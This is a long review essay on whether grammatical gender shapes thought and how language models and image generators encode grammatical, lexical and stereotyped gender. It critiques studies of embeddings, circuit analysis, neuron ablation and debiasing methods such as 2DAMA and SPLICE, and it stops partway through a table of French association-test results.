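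Flint and Ivanova also describe a 2022 study in which Elpers, Jensen and Holmes replicated an experiment that paired pictures of objects with pictures of people. The replication found no effect of participants' native language, but it did find an effect when people learned an artificial language. This fits the Gumbuzi result. People can extend a newly learned rule about sex to objects, but there is little sign that speaking Spanish all their lives makes them do so.

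The evidence also comes from few languages. In a later systematic review, *The influence of grammatical gender on the conceptualization of the world*, Fatemi (2024) finds that studies concentrate on German and English and notes that researchers often leave out the neuter. Samuel and colleagues knew of only one study in their review that tested speakers of a language like Danish, whose two genders don't divide into masculine and feminine.

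### Words for people

Grammar has a clearer effect when the noun refers to people. In *Generically Intended, but Specifically Interpreted*, Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2008) showed participants a sentence about a group, such as musicians, followed by a sentence that mentioned women or men in the group. Participants judged whether the second sentence sensibly continued the first. The French and German sentences named the groups with masculine plurals, which speakers also use for mixed groups.

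English readers followed stereotypes, accepting women more readily after "beauticians" and men more readily after "mechanics". French and German readers accepted men more readily whatever the stereotype, even after the words for "beauticians", so the masculine grammatical form outweighed it.

Later work with the same kind of task suggests that the noun's form is responsible. *Gender Representations Elicited by the Gender Star Form* (Körner, Abraham and colleagues, 2022) compared the German masculine plural with a newer spelling that puts a star before the feminine ending "-innen" to include everyone. Readers tended to think of men after the masculine form and of women after the starred form. Since both forms are German, differences between German and English culture can't explain the result.

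This effect is more reliable than the one for objects, but it may be a different kind of effect. "Les musiciens" ("the musicians") can mean a group of men, so a reader who pictures men has chosen one of the word's ordinary meanings. A table has no sex, so a Spanish speaker who thinks of "la mesa" ("the table") as feminine would have to carry gender over from the grammar to the object.

Animals make a fairer comparison with objects, because a noun like German "die Giraffe" is feminine whatever the giraffe's sex. Samuel and colleagues describe an experiment in which German speakers were more willing than Japanese speakers to accept a false statement about an animal's sex-specific features if the statement matched the grammatical gender of the animal's name. The German speakers showed no such tendency with objects. Across the review, 50% of samples with animate targets supported an effect, compared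 with 27% of those with inanimate targets.

That gap depends on one Italian study, which supplied all 412 samples in the sex assignment task with animate targets. All of them counted as support, and without them the figure for animate targets drops to about 31%. In the voice choice task, inanimate targets produced more support than animate ones (68% against 38%).

Better evidence comes from *Feminine fox, not so feminine box* (Brand, Preininger and colleagues, 2025), a very large study of Czech speakers with both explicit and implicit tasks. It found reliable effects for animals and much weaker ones for inanimate things, mostly in the tasks that asked about gender openly. This makes sense if speakers use a noun's gender to guess an animal's sex when they don't know it, since inanimate things have no sex to guess.

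### Adjectives and verbs in large collections of text

Laboratory answers may differ from what people write. Williams, Cotterell and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns*, examined large text collections in six languages with grammatical gender. They measured the mutual information between a noun's gender g and the adjectives a that describe it:

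I(G; A) = Σ p(g, a) log [ p(g, a) / (p(g) p(a)) ]

This measure is zero if gender and adjectives are independent, and it grows as adjectives better predict the noun's gender. Suppose half of all nouns are feminine, but 90% of the nouns that writers call "ripe" are feminine. Seeing "ripe" then raises the probability that the noun is feminine from 50% to 90%. Williams and colleagues found a statistically significant relationship in all six languages, both for adjectives and for verbs that take the noun as subject or object.

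The example also shows why such a relationship may have nothing to do with women. Many Spanish names for fruit are feminine, such as "la manzana" (the apple), while the names of the trees they grow on are often masculine, such as "el manzano" (the apple tree). Writers call apples ripe and trees tall because of what apples and trees are like. If nouns with similar meanings tend to share a gender, adjectives will predict gender even if writers pay no attention to gender.

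Stańczak, Du and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in a follow-up, and Flint and Ivanova report that the relationship between gender and adjectives disappears once the analysis controls for the noun's meaning. Like the replications, this result suggests that speakers do not choose noticeably different adjectives for an object because its name is feminine.

A model can still associate objects with women and men. Flint and Ivanova examined fastText, a system that represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. They used 36 nouns that have opposite genders in Spanish and German, so the meaning stayed constant while the gender changed. In each language, masculine nouns were relatively closer to the word for "man" and feminine nouns to the word for "woman". English, the control, showed no such difference between the two groups.

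Shared grammar is a likely cause. "Puente" ("bridge") and "hombre" ("man") both follow "el" and "un", so a system that learns from neighbouring words will place them closer together, regardless of what Spanish speakers think about bridges. Flint and Ivanova also compared the nouns with adjectives that people associate with women or men. In Spanish, they included both the masculine and feminine forms of each adjective so that matching endings would not produce the result. The effect remained, but in German it was about a quarter as large. With BERT, an early language model that takes the whole sentence into account, the effect held in Spanish but not in most of the German tests.

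German articles may partly explain the weaker effect. "Der" goes with masculine nouns in the nominative case but with feminine nouns in the dative, so it is a poorer clue to gender than "el". Whatever the cause, a model can learn from text an association between objects and women that the people who wrote the text do not have. Researchers can use this association to look for grammatical gender in a model with only nouns for objects.

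### Language models that describe nouns

In *What an Elegant Bridge*, Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024) repeated the adjective experiment with language models instead of people. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, to describe common nouns in ten languages, including French, German, Latvian and Hindi. They prompted it 50 times for each noun and kept the most frequent adjectives. They translated the adjectives into English because the ending of a word like Spanish "bonita" ("pretty") would reveal that the noun was feminine. They left out neuter nouns and trained a small neural network to predict from the English adjectives alone whether the original noun was masculine or feminine.

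Mihaylov and Shtedritski first trained and tested a separate classifier in each language. Accuracy ranged from 54% in Hindi to 69% in Greek and averaged 62%. They then trained a classifier on nine languages and tested it on the tenth. Accuracy averaged 58%, with 63% in Portuguese, 52% in Latvian and 49% in Hindi. For Llama-2-7B, another small model, the average was 65% on the first test and 59% on the second. They conclude that the models have similar biases in different languages.

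Chance can be higher than 50%, however. Mihaylov and Shtedritski aimed for equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns, but their separate accuracies for the two genders imply that about three quarters of the Italian test nouns were masculine. A classifier that always answered "masculine" would have scored about 75% in Italian, more than the 68% they report. Averaging the accuracies for masculine and feminine nouns avoids this problem. This gives 64% for Italian, and the averages over all ten languages stay close to 62% and 58%, so the adjectives do carry a little information about gender.

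Word meaning could explain most of that information. If a model describes fruit as ripe in both Spanish and Italian, and most nouns for fruit are feminine in both languages, a classifier trained on Italian will work in Spanish. Spanish, Italian, French and Portuguese also inherited many nouns from Latin with their gender, so "moon" is feminine in all four. A classifier trained on three of these languages can learn to associate the adjectives used for the moon with a feminine noun, and then classify "moon" correctly in the fourth. This explanation fits the lack of transfer to Hindi and the weak transfer to Latvian, which are more distant from the other languages.

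Nouns for people may also contribute. In Spanish, "brave" and "dedicated" went mostly with masculine nouns, and both are unusual ways to describe an object. If some of the nouns were words like "soldado" ("soldier"), the classifier could succeed by picking up ordinary stereotypes about men.

Mihaylov and Shtedritski also compared languages with each other, but the result is harder to interpret. For each adjective, they calculated the share of its nouns that were masculine, then computed the cosine similarity between the lists of shares in two languages. The similarity was high among the Romance, Slavic and Germanic languages and low for Greek, Hindi and Latvian. But all the shares are positive, which pushes the cosine up. If two adjectives have masculine shares of 0.4 and 0.6 in one language and 0.6 and 0.4 in another, the preferences are opposite, yet the cosine is 0.92. It would be −1 if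 the average share were subtracted first.

Boroditsky and colleagues avoided most of these problems by choosing objects with opposite genders in Spanish and German. The same choice would help here, because if a model described bridges as more elegant in German than in Spanish, and keys as more elegant in Spanish than in German, the nouns' meanings could not be the reason. Mihaylov and Shtedritski instead used common nouns in each language, so their results show that a noun's gender is related to its description, but not that one affects the other.

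### Grammatical gender in generated images

In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) tested text-to-image models on 200 words in French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian whose grammatical gender conflicts with a stereotype. For example, French "une sentinelle" ("a guard") is feminine, but people tend to think of guards as men, and "un commérage" ("gossip") is masculine, though people associate gossip with women. The researchers prompted the models for a picture of one person representing each word, then compared the results with those for English and Chinese translations.

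They used four prompts per word and generated four images per prompt with each of three systems, DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux Pro 1.1, or 28,800 images in total. Three other models labeled each picture as showing a man or a woman, and a label counted only if at least two of them agreed. The table shows the share of men among the pictures with a clear label, averaged over the five languages and three systems.

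| Words | English prompt | Chinese prompt | Prompt in the gendered language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatically masculine, stereotypically feminine | 23% | 32% | 74% |
| Grammatically feminine, stereotypically masculine | 65% | 80% | 62% |

Masculine words produced far more images of men than their English translations did, and the difference was significant in all 15 combinations of language and system. Feminine words produced images of women 38% of the time, barely more than the 35% for English. Only seven of the 15 differences for feminine words were significant, and in three of those seven, the feminine words produced fewer images of women than English did. In German, for example, DALL-E 3 drew women 25% of the time for feminine words and 53% of the time for the English translations.

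Saeed and colleagues attribute the weak feminine effect partly to developers' efforts to reduce gender bias in English, which would already have raised the number of women in pictures generated from English prompts. The Chinese results are consistent with this, since feminine words produced 18 percentage points more women than their Chinese translations. The experiment does not test this explanation, though, because it does not compare versions of a system with and without such efforts.

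A preference for men could produce much the same pattern. In the gendered languages, the systems drew men in 74% of pictures for masculine words and 62% for feminine words. A system that drew a man about two thirds of the time, regardless of the noun, would come close to both figures. Its masculine effect would look strong only because the English translations of those words produced so few men. The French prompts might encourage pictures of men, because even the feminine versions contain masculine words such as "un humain" ("a human").

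The stereotype had a large effect in Chinese, so a non-English prompt alone is not enough to make the systems ignore the noun. A preference for men would not by itself explain why masculine words produced 12 percentage points more men than feminine words, when the stereotypes attached to the masculine words should have produced fewer. Grammar probably has some effect, but the 51-point increase over English may overstate it.

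Some of the prompts also indicate the person's gender. One German prompt describes someone concentrating on "ihre Aufgabe" ("her task") for feminine words and "seine Aufgabe" ("his task") for masculine words. The Spanish list includes "la boxeadora", a female boxer, and the French list includes "un sage-femme", which a French speaker would use for a male midwife. The correct picture shows a woman for "la boxeadora" and a man for "un sage-femme". These prompts test whether the system matches referential gender, the gender of the person described.

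Translation can change a word's meaning. English "gossip" can mean a person who gossips, but French "commérage" means only the talk, so the two prompts describe different pictures. Stereotypes may also differ between countries, and the five annotators judged the English meaning of each word. If French people pictured a particular job differently from English speakers, that cultural difference would look like an effect of grammar.

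Using nouns whose gender stays the same whether the person is a man or a woman would avoid much of this. "Une sentinelle" is a good choice because it is feminine even when the guard is a man, and French also has the masculine "un garde" for much the same job. Comparing prompts that differ only in which of these words they use would keep the language, the culture and most of the meaning the same. If "une sentinelle" still produced more women than "un garde", grammatical gender would be the most likely explanation.

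## Do English models keep facts about gender apart from stereotypes?

A model that continues "The nurse laughed because" with "she" is relying on a stereotype (social gender), while one that continues "The queen laughed because" with "she" is using the meaning of the word (lexical gender). Debiasing should weaken the first tendency and preserve the second, which is possible only if the model represents the two at least partly separately. English is a good language for testing this because it has many words of both kinds.

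Tests in English cannot show whether a model separates gender facts or stereotypes from grammatical gender, because English prompts contain almost no grammatical agreement that an intervention could disrupt or leave intact. A model could fully separate the stereotype about "nurse" from the fact about "mother" in English and still confuse both with the choice between "el" and "la" in Spanish. Veloso and Schütze, who provide the most detailed English evidence, leave open whether their findings hold in languages with grammatical gender.

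Researchers first looked for gender in word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found a gender direction in an embedding trained on Google News. They erased it from words with no gender in their definition, such as "nurse", and left it in words such as "queen". A word list isn't enough for a modern language model, because the activation at "nurse" depends on the context and should carry female gender if the text has already called the nurse "she". Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, traced gender through the components of GPT-2, an early language model. When they replaced "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that", the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" rose from 0.14 to 13.1. They then kept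 "nurse" in the prompt and gave individual components the values they would have had with "man". A small part of the network accounted for much of the effect. But "nurse" is female only by stereotype and "man" is male by definition, so the swap can't show whether those components carry stereotypes or facts about gender.

### Circuits for facts and stereotypes

Veloso and Schütze built GKnow, a benchmark that covers both gender facts and gender stereotypes. Each prompt contains a clue to someone's gender, and the model has to predict a gendered word, shown here in brackets.

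| Clue | Predicting a pronoun | Predicting a gender | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | – | She identifies as (female) | Fact |
| Gender word | The woman is nice, isn't (she) | – | Fact |
| Name | Mary is nice, isn't (she) | Mary identifies as (female) | Fact |
| Lexically gendered noun | The sister is nice, isn't (she) | The sister identifies as (female) | Fact |
| Stereotyped noun | The nurse is nice, isn't (she) | The nurse identifies as (female) | Stereotype |

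The full benchmark also has models predict names and nouns, which brings it to 20 combinations, 12 factual and 8 involving a stereotype. The main analysis uses only the combinations in the table, because the models assigned the expected names and nouns a probability below 1%.

For each combination, Veloso and Schütze looked for a *circuit*, a small set of connections between model components that is enough to make the prediction. They ran the model on each prompt and on a version with the subject's gender reversed. They then estimated how much the answer would change if a component u passed its activation from the reversed prompt to a later component v:

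score(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's activations on the original and reversed prompts. The rest of the formula measures how sensitive the model's loss L is to v, averaged over m = 5 points between the two prompts. Veloso and Schütze kept the highest-scoring connections and tried larger and larger sets until one reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance. Their smallest set, 10,000 connections, is less than 1% of the total.

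The circuits for facts and stereotypes shared many connections, and a circuit for one often worked on the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the circuit for naming the gender of a stereotyped noun fully reproduced the model's performance at naming gender from a pronoun. Circuits found with lexically gendered nouns worked best on other combinations, and those found with names worked worst.

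Some of this overlap was probably inevitable, because the prompts all end in the same few words and their circuits must share whatever produces "she" or "female". The reversed prompts add to the overlap by replacing a stereotyped subject such as "the nurse" with a word like "male". This compares a stereotype with a definition, so connections that carry the definition will score highly in both circuits. Replacing "nurse" with "plumber" would be a better test of the stereotype alone. Even a connection that both circuits need could carry the two kinds of gender along different directions.

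### Switching off neurons

Veloso and Schütze also tested individual neurons, the smallest units of a model's layers. To measure how much each neuron mattered, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the effect on the expected answer. They then set to zero the neurons that mattered most for naming the gender of a stereotyped noun, as someone trying to debias the model might do.

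The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B divided its probability between the expected answer, the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person"), before and after 50 neurons were switched off.

| Prompts | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | Expected | 67.7% | 47.0% |
| | Opposite | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| | Neutral | 3.4% | 29.2% |
| Fact | Expected | 91.5% | 79.9% |
| | Opposite | 7.2% | 12.4% |
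| | Neutral | 1.3% | 7.8% |

The probability of the stereotyped answer fell by about 21 percentage points, and that of the correct factual answer fell by about 12. On stereotype prompts, the lost probability went to neutral words, as a developer would want. On factual prompts, the model originally preferred the correct answer every time, but afterwards it preferred the opposite gender in 5.5% of cases and the neutral word in another 5%.

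Ablation can also set the neurons to their average value instead of zero. In Llama, this had a much smaller effect, lowering the stereotyped answer to 61.5% and the factual one to 88.2%. In Olmo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it lowered the stereotyped answer from 63.7% to 49.8% and the factual one from 90.1% to 57.5%. The factual answer fell more than twice as far as the stereotyped one, the reverse of the pattern in Llama. How much ablation reduces stereotyped answers compared with factual ones thus depends heavily on the model, and the size of both effects can depend on the ablation method.

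Veloso and Schütze also switched off only the neurons that appeared in the stereotype set and in none of the factual sets. If the model had separate neurons for stereotypes, this should have weakened the stereotype without affecting the facts. It changed almost nothing, and the probability of the stereotyped answer rose by 0.3 points. This is some of the best evidence that gender facts and stereotypes share neurons, although neurons unique to one set may have been less important to begin with.

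Ablation also impairs more than the model's handling of gender. Across the prompts designed to elicit a pronoun after a stereotyped noun, Olmo's ten most likely continuations included a total of 308 personal pronouns. Switching off five neurons cut that to 130, with verbs taking many of the pronouns' places. Some of the neurons that matter for predicting pronouns don't distinguish women from men. One in Llama raises the probability of "him" and its German equivalents "ihn" and "ihm", and lowers that of "he". Removing a neuron like that would harm the model's grammar both for stereotyped nouns like "nurse" and for nouns like "king", which specify gender by definition.

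### Why a bias benchmark can miss the damage

The stereotype prompts alone would not reveal the problem with the Llama result, because the model appeared to improve on them. It became less likely to call a nurse "she" and more likely to use a neutral word. StereoSet, a widely used bias benchmark that measures whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, would not reveal the problem either. The probability of the stereotyped option fell from 65.3% to 62.6%, a change in the desired direction but not a statistically significant one.

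Yu and Ananiadou (2025) report this kind of success in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*. They edited 50 neurons in Llama-7B, an older model, after filtering out neurons that affected other tasks. The model's StereoSet score, which rewards sensible choices and the absence of a preference for stereotypes, rose from 58.5 to 61.6. Its reading comprehension and arithmetic were unharmed. They did not test whether the model still used "she" for a queen. This was worth testing because one of the neurons they traced in the prediction "The nurse is a woman" also promotes "mother", "daughter" and "sister".

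Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023) built the benchmark *DiFair* from some sentences that reveal a person's gender and others that don't. They give a model one score for preferring a gender in the first group (a) and another for having no preference in the second (b), then combine them as 2ab/(a + b). A model that always gives women and men equal probability has a = 0 and b = 1, so its combined score is 0. In models from around 2020 and earlier, they found that debiasing usually made predictions more neutral but reduced gender knowledge. One weakness of their measure is that it uses the size of the preference but not its direction, so a model that strongly preferred "he" for a queen would get credit for knowledge.

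Veloso and Schütze ran part of DiFair on Llama after switching off ten neurons. The gap between masculine and feminine words shrank from 45.6 to 40.3 points in sentences that reveal gender. In neutral sentences it shrank only from 6.5 to 5.8 points, a change that was not statistically significant. Switching off the neurons reduced the model's knowledge without clearly making it fairer, though the test used only 49 sentences that reveal gender and 63 neutral ones.

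Steering studies can have the same problem. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) extracted a gender vector from each of eight models by asking it which gender a sentence described. They then removed each activation's component along that vector. Their bias score is the typical size of P(female) − P(male) in the model's answers. It fell in every model, from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo-2-7B.

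However, about half of the sentences still contained words that define someone's gender. If a sentence mentions "she" and the model correctly answers "female", the difference is close to 1 and counts as bias. A score near zero therefore means that the model no longer relies on stereotypes, but also that it can no longer identify someone's gender when the sentence specifies it.

The vectors also affected stereotypes. When Cyberey and colleagues asked Qwen-1.8B what people with various names did for a living, removing the gender component narrowed the gap between women's and men's names for most of the common job titles. But *Observable Propagation* (2023) found that a model used the same features to predict a pronoun and a likely occupation from a gendered name. Removing those features from "Mary" might therefore make the model less likely to call her a nurse, but also less likely to call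 her "she".

### Removing stereotypes and keeping facts

Some methods try to avoid this damage by specifying what to keep. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) collected activations from prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because", covering 219 professions and 13 word pairs such as "king" and "queen". Their method, 2DAMA, edits the weights of about a third of the model's layers. In each of those layers, it erases the dimensions that correlate with stereotypes, except for a few that carry mostly factual gender.

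They evaluated it on other professions by fitting the equation

y = aₛxₛ + a_f x_f + b

where y is the probability of "he" minus that of "she", and xₛ and x_f measure how strongly a word suggests a man by stereotype and by definition. In Llama 2 13B, the influence of stereotypes (aₛ) fell from 0.244 to 0.119, or by 51%. The influence of facts (a_f) fell from 0.322 to 0.206, or by 36%. So the method favoured facts, but still lost more than a third of their influence.

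Its advantage over simpler erasure comes partly from editing less. In Llama 3 8B, the version with no protection for facts cut the stereotype by 68% and the facts by 53%. The version with protection cut the stereotype by 47% and the facts by 37%.

In Llama 2 13B, factual gender was concentrated in a few dimensions with a strong signal, while stereotypes were spread over many dimensions with weak signals. The two signals still overlapped considerably. In each edited layer, 2DAMA erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender, which it was meant to protect. If the two signals had been orthogonal, removing stereotypes would have left the covariance with factual gender unchanged.

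Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, show that two signals can be separated even when they overlap. Suppose a stereotype changes an activation by (1, 0) and a definition changes it by (1, 1). Ordinary erasure sets the first number to zero, which removes the stereotype but turns the definition into (0, 1). Replacing every activation (a, b) with (b, b) instead turns the stereotype into (0, 0) and leaves the definition at (1, 1).

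Their method, SPLICE, does this in a space with thousands of dimensions. It looks for the smallest change P to the activations x that satisfies two conditions:

P·Cov(x, stereotype) = 0 and P·Cov(x, fact) = Cov(x, fact)

The first condition requires removing everything a linear probe could use to detect the stereotype, and the second requires keeping the factual gender information. Both can hold only if the model does not encode the stereotype and the facts along the same direction.

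Holstege and colleagues compared SPLICE with SAL and LEACE, which erase the same stereotype signal but don't protect facts. They applied all three methods to the last layer of Llama models. The table shows how many times larger the odds of "he" over "she" become with each one-point rise in a word's stereotype or fact score. A value of 1 would mean no influence.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
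|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed the stereotype about equally well, but they differed greatly in how much factual gender information remained. SPLICE preserved this information imperfectly, weakening it in Llama 3 and exaggerating it in Llama 2.

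The three methods also discard the same linear information. Holstege and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, a simple classifier retrained on the edited activations would make the same predictions whichever method was used. In the two-number example, (0, 1) and (1, 1) both preserve the value of b, and a new probe could use either. But the model itself has not been retrained. If its final step uses the first number, the definition will affect its output after SPLICE but not after ordinary erasure. So at least at the last layer, much of the damage to facts comes from how the edit rearranges the activations.

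The entanglement that Veloso and Schütze found between gender facts and stereotypes is therefore probably real, but neuron ablation exaggerates it. A neuron adds to the model's activations along one fixed direction, which can overlap with both the stereotype and the fact. Ablating the neuron removes both contributions, for "nurse" and "queen" alike. An edit that can combine many dimensions has more ways to separate the stereotype from the fact.

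SPLICE's success is limited to the last layer, just before the model chooses a word, and Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in middle layers. A model could therefore use the same features for factual and stereotypical gender through much of its processing and still have separable directions for them in the last layer.

### Translation into languages with agreement

Limisiewicz and colleagues also applied 2DAMA to ALMA-R 13B, a translation model built on Llama 2. They prompted it to translate sentences such as "The salesperson is there" into German or Czech. The German translation has to use either "der" or "die", so a gender stereotype about the job shows up in its grammar.

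They tested the model on WinoMT, a set of English sentences in which a pronoun reveals the gender of someone with a particular job. ΔS measures how much better the translations are when that gender fits the stereotype, and ΔG measures how much better they are for men than for women. Both would be zero for an unbiased model.

| Version | German ΔS | German ΔG | Czech ΔS | Czech ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
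| Original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| Erasure without protection | 20.5 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| 2DAMA | 22.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| 2DAMA, more protection | 22.1 | −10.1 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

Every edit reduced the effect of stereotypes, but erasure without protection made the translations considerably worse for women than for men. Protecting factual gender reduced this gap. In German, it removed the increase caused by erasure, though the stronger setting overcorrected and favoured women. In Czech, the gap remained larger than in the original model at both settings.

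Debiasing may also have affected grammar. On ordinary text, 2DAMA lowered a score for matching a human translation from 58.1 to 54.8 in German and from 53.8 to 49.9 in Czech. Translation into English, which needs no gender agreement, lost at most half a point. Damage to gender agreement could explain this difference, but the edit might have harmed other parts of German and Czech, since its prompts all asked for translations into those languages. Counting errors in the articles and adjectives used with nouns for objects would help distinguish these explanations, because the word for "table" has a grammatical gender in both languages but no stereotype to remove.

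## Can grammatical gender be separated from social gender inside a model?

In English, a model's representations of gender stereotypes overlap with its representations of facts about gender, though some edits can weaken the stereotypes and keep most of the facts. Spanish and German also have grammatical gender, which applies to the words for tables and keys as well as the words for nurses. If a model represents grammatical gender separately from social gender, a researcher should be able to remove grammatical gender and still find the stereotypes about nurses and engineers. Removing the stereotypes should likewise leave the agreement in "la mesa" ("the table") intact.

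Researchers have mostly tried the first operation. They began with static word embeddings, in which a word such as "mesa" has the same list of numbers in every sentence.

### Centuries and managers

*How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) measured how much grammatical gender distorts the similarity between inanimate nouns. It divided 529 pairs of these nouns, taken from a standard word-similarity test, by whether the two nouns have the same gender. For example, the Italian nouns "viaggio" ("journey", masculine) and "gita" ("trip", feminine) differ in gender. Nouns that share a gender might also be closer in meaning, so the study used the English translations of the same pairs as a baseline. The table shows the average cosine similarity.

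| Language | Pairs with the same gender | Pairs with different genders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| English baseline for Italian | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| English baseline for German | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

Sharing a gender made nouns more similar in Italian and German, by 0.048 and 0.033 more than the English baseline, respectively. In English, "journey" is one of the ten nearest neighbours of "trip", but in Italian, "viaggio" ("journey", masculine) is not among the ten nearest neighbours of "gita" ("trip", feminine), most of which are feminine.

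Italian nouns for things also score as male or female. On the direction from "lei" ("she") to "lui" ("he"), "secolo" ("century") scores 0.073 and "zuppa" ("soup") scores −0.079. These scores are similar in size to those of some English occupation words on the matching English direction, where "manager" scores 0.06 and "nurse" −0.10. If a researcher applied the English measure of bias to Italian, "secolo" would therefore count as slightly more male-biased than "manager" does in English.

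Gonen and colleagues then tried the erasure method that Bolukbasi and colleagues had developed for English. As intended, every inanimate noun then scored zero on the direction between women and men. But the difference between same-gender and different-gender pairs in Italian fell only from 0.057 to 0.049, a drop equal to a sixth of the excess over English. Gonen and colleagues conclude that gender is deeply embedded in the representation and hard to remove after training. The result also suggests that grammatical and social gender are partly separate. If grammatical gender lay entirely along the direction between women and men, erasing that direction would have removed it.

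Changing the training text worked much better. Converting the words around each Italian noun to their feminine forms removed 92% of the excess, and replacing the words around each German noun with their dictionary forms removed all of it. An early Italian version, which converted words to the masculine instead, removed only 35% because of a small leak. It sometimes turned the feminine article "delle" into the masculine "degli", but most masculine nouns take the more common "dei", so a frequent "degli" still indicated that a noun was feminine.

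With the cleaned embeddings, a simple alignment also translated slightly more Italian nouns correctly into English (60.0%, up from 58.7%), so grammatical gender seems to be a small obstacle to sharing meaning between languages.

This kind of cleaning may also remove social gender. The Italian conversion list turns "lui" ("he") into "lei" ("she"), which hides one of the main clues to a person's gender. Gonen and colleagues did not test whether the new embeddings still distinguished women from men. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that reducing a text to dictionary forms may weaken both grammatical gender and stereotypes. It also found that the grammatical associations were larger than the stereotypical ones.

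### Subtracting one direction from another

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, looked for two directions in Spanish and French embeddings without changing the training text. They derived the first from pairs such as "mujer" ("woman") and "hombre" ("man"). They found the second, the grammatical direction, by applying linear discriminant analysis to about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. This method finds the direction that best separates two groups relative to the spread within each. The grammatical direction predicted the gender of new nouns with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

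The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, so they overlapped. This is unsurprising, because "mujer" and "hombre" differ in grammar as well as meaning. Zhou and colleagues therefore subtracted the overlap:

dₛ = d − (d·g)g

Here d is the direction from "hombre" to "mujer" and g is the grammatical gender direction, both of length 1, and dₛ is the paper's "semantic gender direction".

Suppose again that a word has two numbers, the first for a person's gender and the second for feminine agreement. Let d be (0.8, 0.6) and g be (0, 1). Then d·g is 0.6, and dₛ is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1), or (0.8, 0).

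| Word | Embedding | Score on d | Score on dₛ |
|---|---|---|---|
| mesa (table, feminine) | (0, 5) | 3 | 0 |
| mapa (map, masculine) | (0, −5) | −3 | 0 |
| enfermera (female nurse) | (5, 5) | 7 | 4 |
| enfermero (male nurse) | (−2.5, −5) | −5 | −2 |

Before the subtraction, the table looks female and the map looks male. Afterwards both are neutral, while the two nurses remain on opposite sides.

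This works only if g contains nothing but grammar. The noun lists of Zhou and colleagues included some nouns for people, such as "woman". Nouns for things can carry stereotypes too. *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages* (Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan, 2022) gives the examples of the feminine noun "moda" ("fashion") and the masculine noun "baloncesto" ("basketball"). Suppose that words like these tilt g to (0.6, 0.8). Then d·g is 0.96 and dₛ becomes (0.224, −0.168). The female nurse and the male nurse now both score 0.28, and the table looks male, with a score of −0.84. The scores no longer separate women from men, and they now follow grammatical gender with the sign reversed.

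Subtraction always makes dₛ and g orthogonal, so their orthogonality is not evidence that the model separates social gender from grammatical gender. The scores of individual words are better evidence. In the sample of Spanish words that Zhou and colleagues plotted, most nouns for things had semantic scores near zero, while masculine and feminine job titles fell on opposite sides of zero. This looks more like the first version of the example than the second.

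The feminine job titles were also further from zero than the masculine ones (see the table above). Zhou and colleagues treat this asymmetry as bias, but the masculine generic could produce much of it. Because "enfermeros" also covers mixed groups, it should indicate men less strongly than "enfermeras" indicates women, even without any stereotype about nursing. The masculine generic could also explain their finding that English "lawyer" is closer to "abogado" than to "abogada" (a female lawyer). A stereotype would show more clearly in differences between occupations, for instance if the asymmetry were larger for nurses than for lawyers.

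To correct the asymmetry, they moved the two forms of each job title to the same distance from zero along dₛ. Their measure of bias, the difference in how strongly masculine and feminine titles are associated with gender, fell from 3.69 to 0.31 in Spanish, which is close to what the edit guarantees. Debiasing the English embeddings and then aligning the Spanish ones with them lowered the measure only to 3.57. This alignment mostly rotates the Spanish embeddings together, so the angles between them hardly change.

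### Stereotypes after the grammar is gone

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan tested more directly whether stereotypes survive the removal of grammatical gender. They used fastText embeddings in five languages and tried to exclude all nouns for people. A linear classifier trained on 6,000 nouns could tell masculine from feminine with over 96% accuracy. They erased the direction it used and trained a new classifier, which still reached an average of 75%. They repeated this for up to 15 rounds, until accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

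They ran association tests before and after, which measure whether one set of words is closer than another to words for men or women. The results are effect sizes, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The first test in the table measures whether feminine nouns for things are closer to words like "mother" and masculine ones to words like "father". The other two measure whether science is associated with men more than the humanities are, and careers more than family.

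| Language | Nouns for things | Men and science | Men and careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.82 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.77 → 1.14 |
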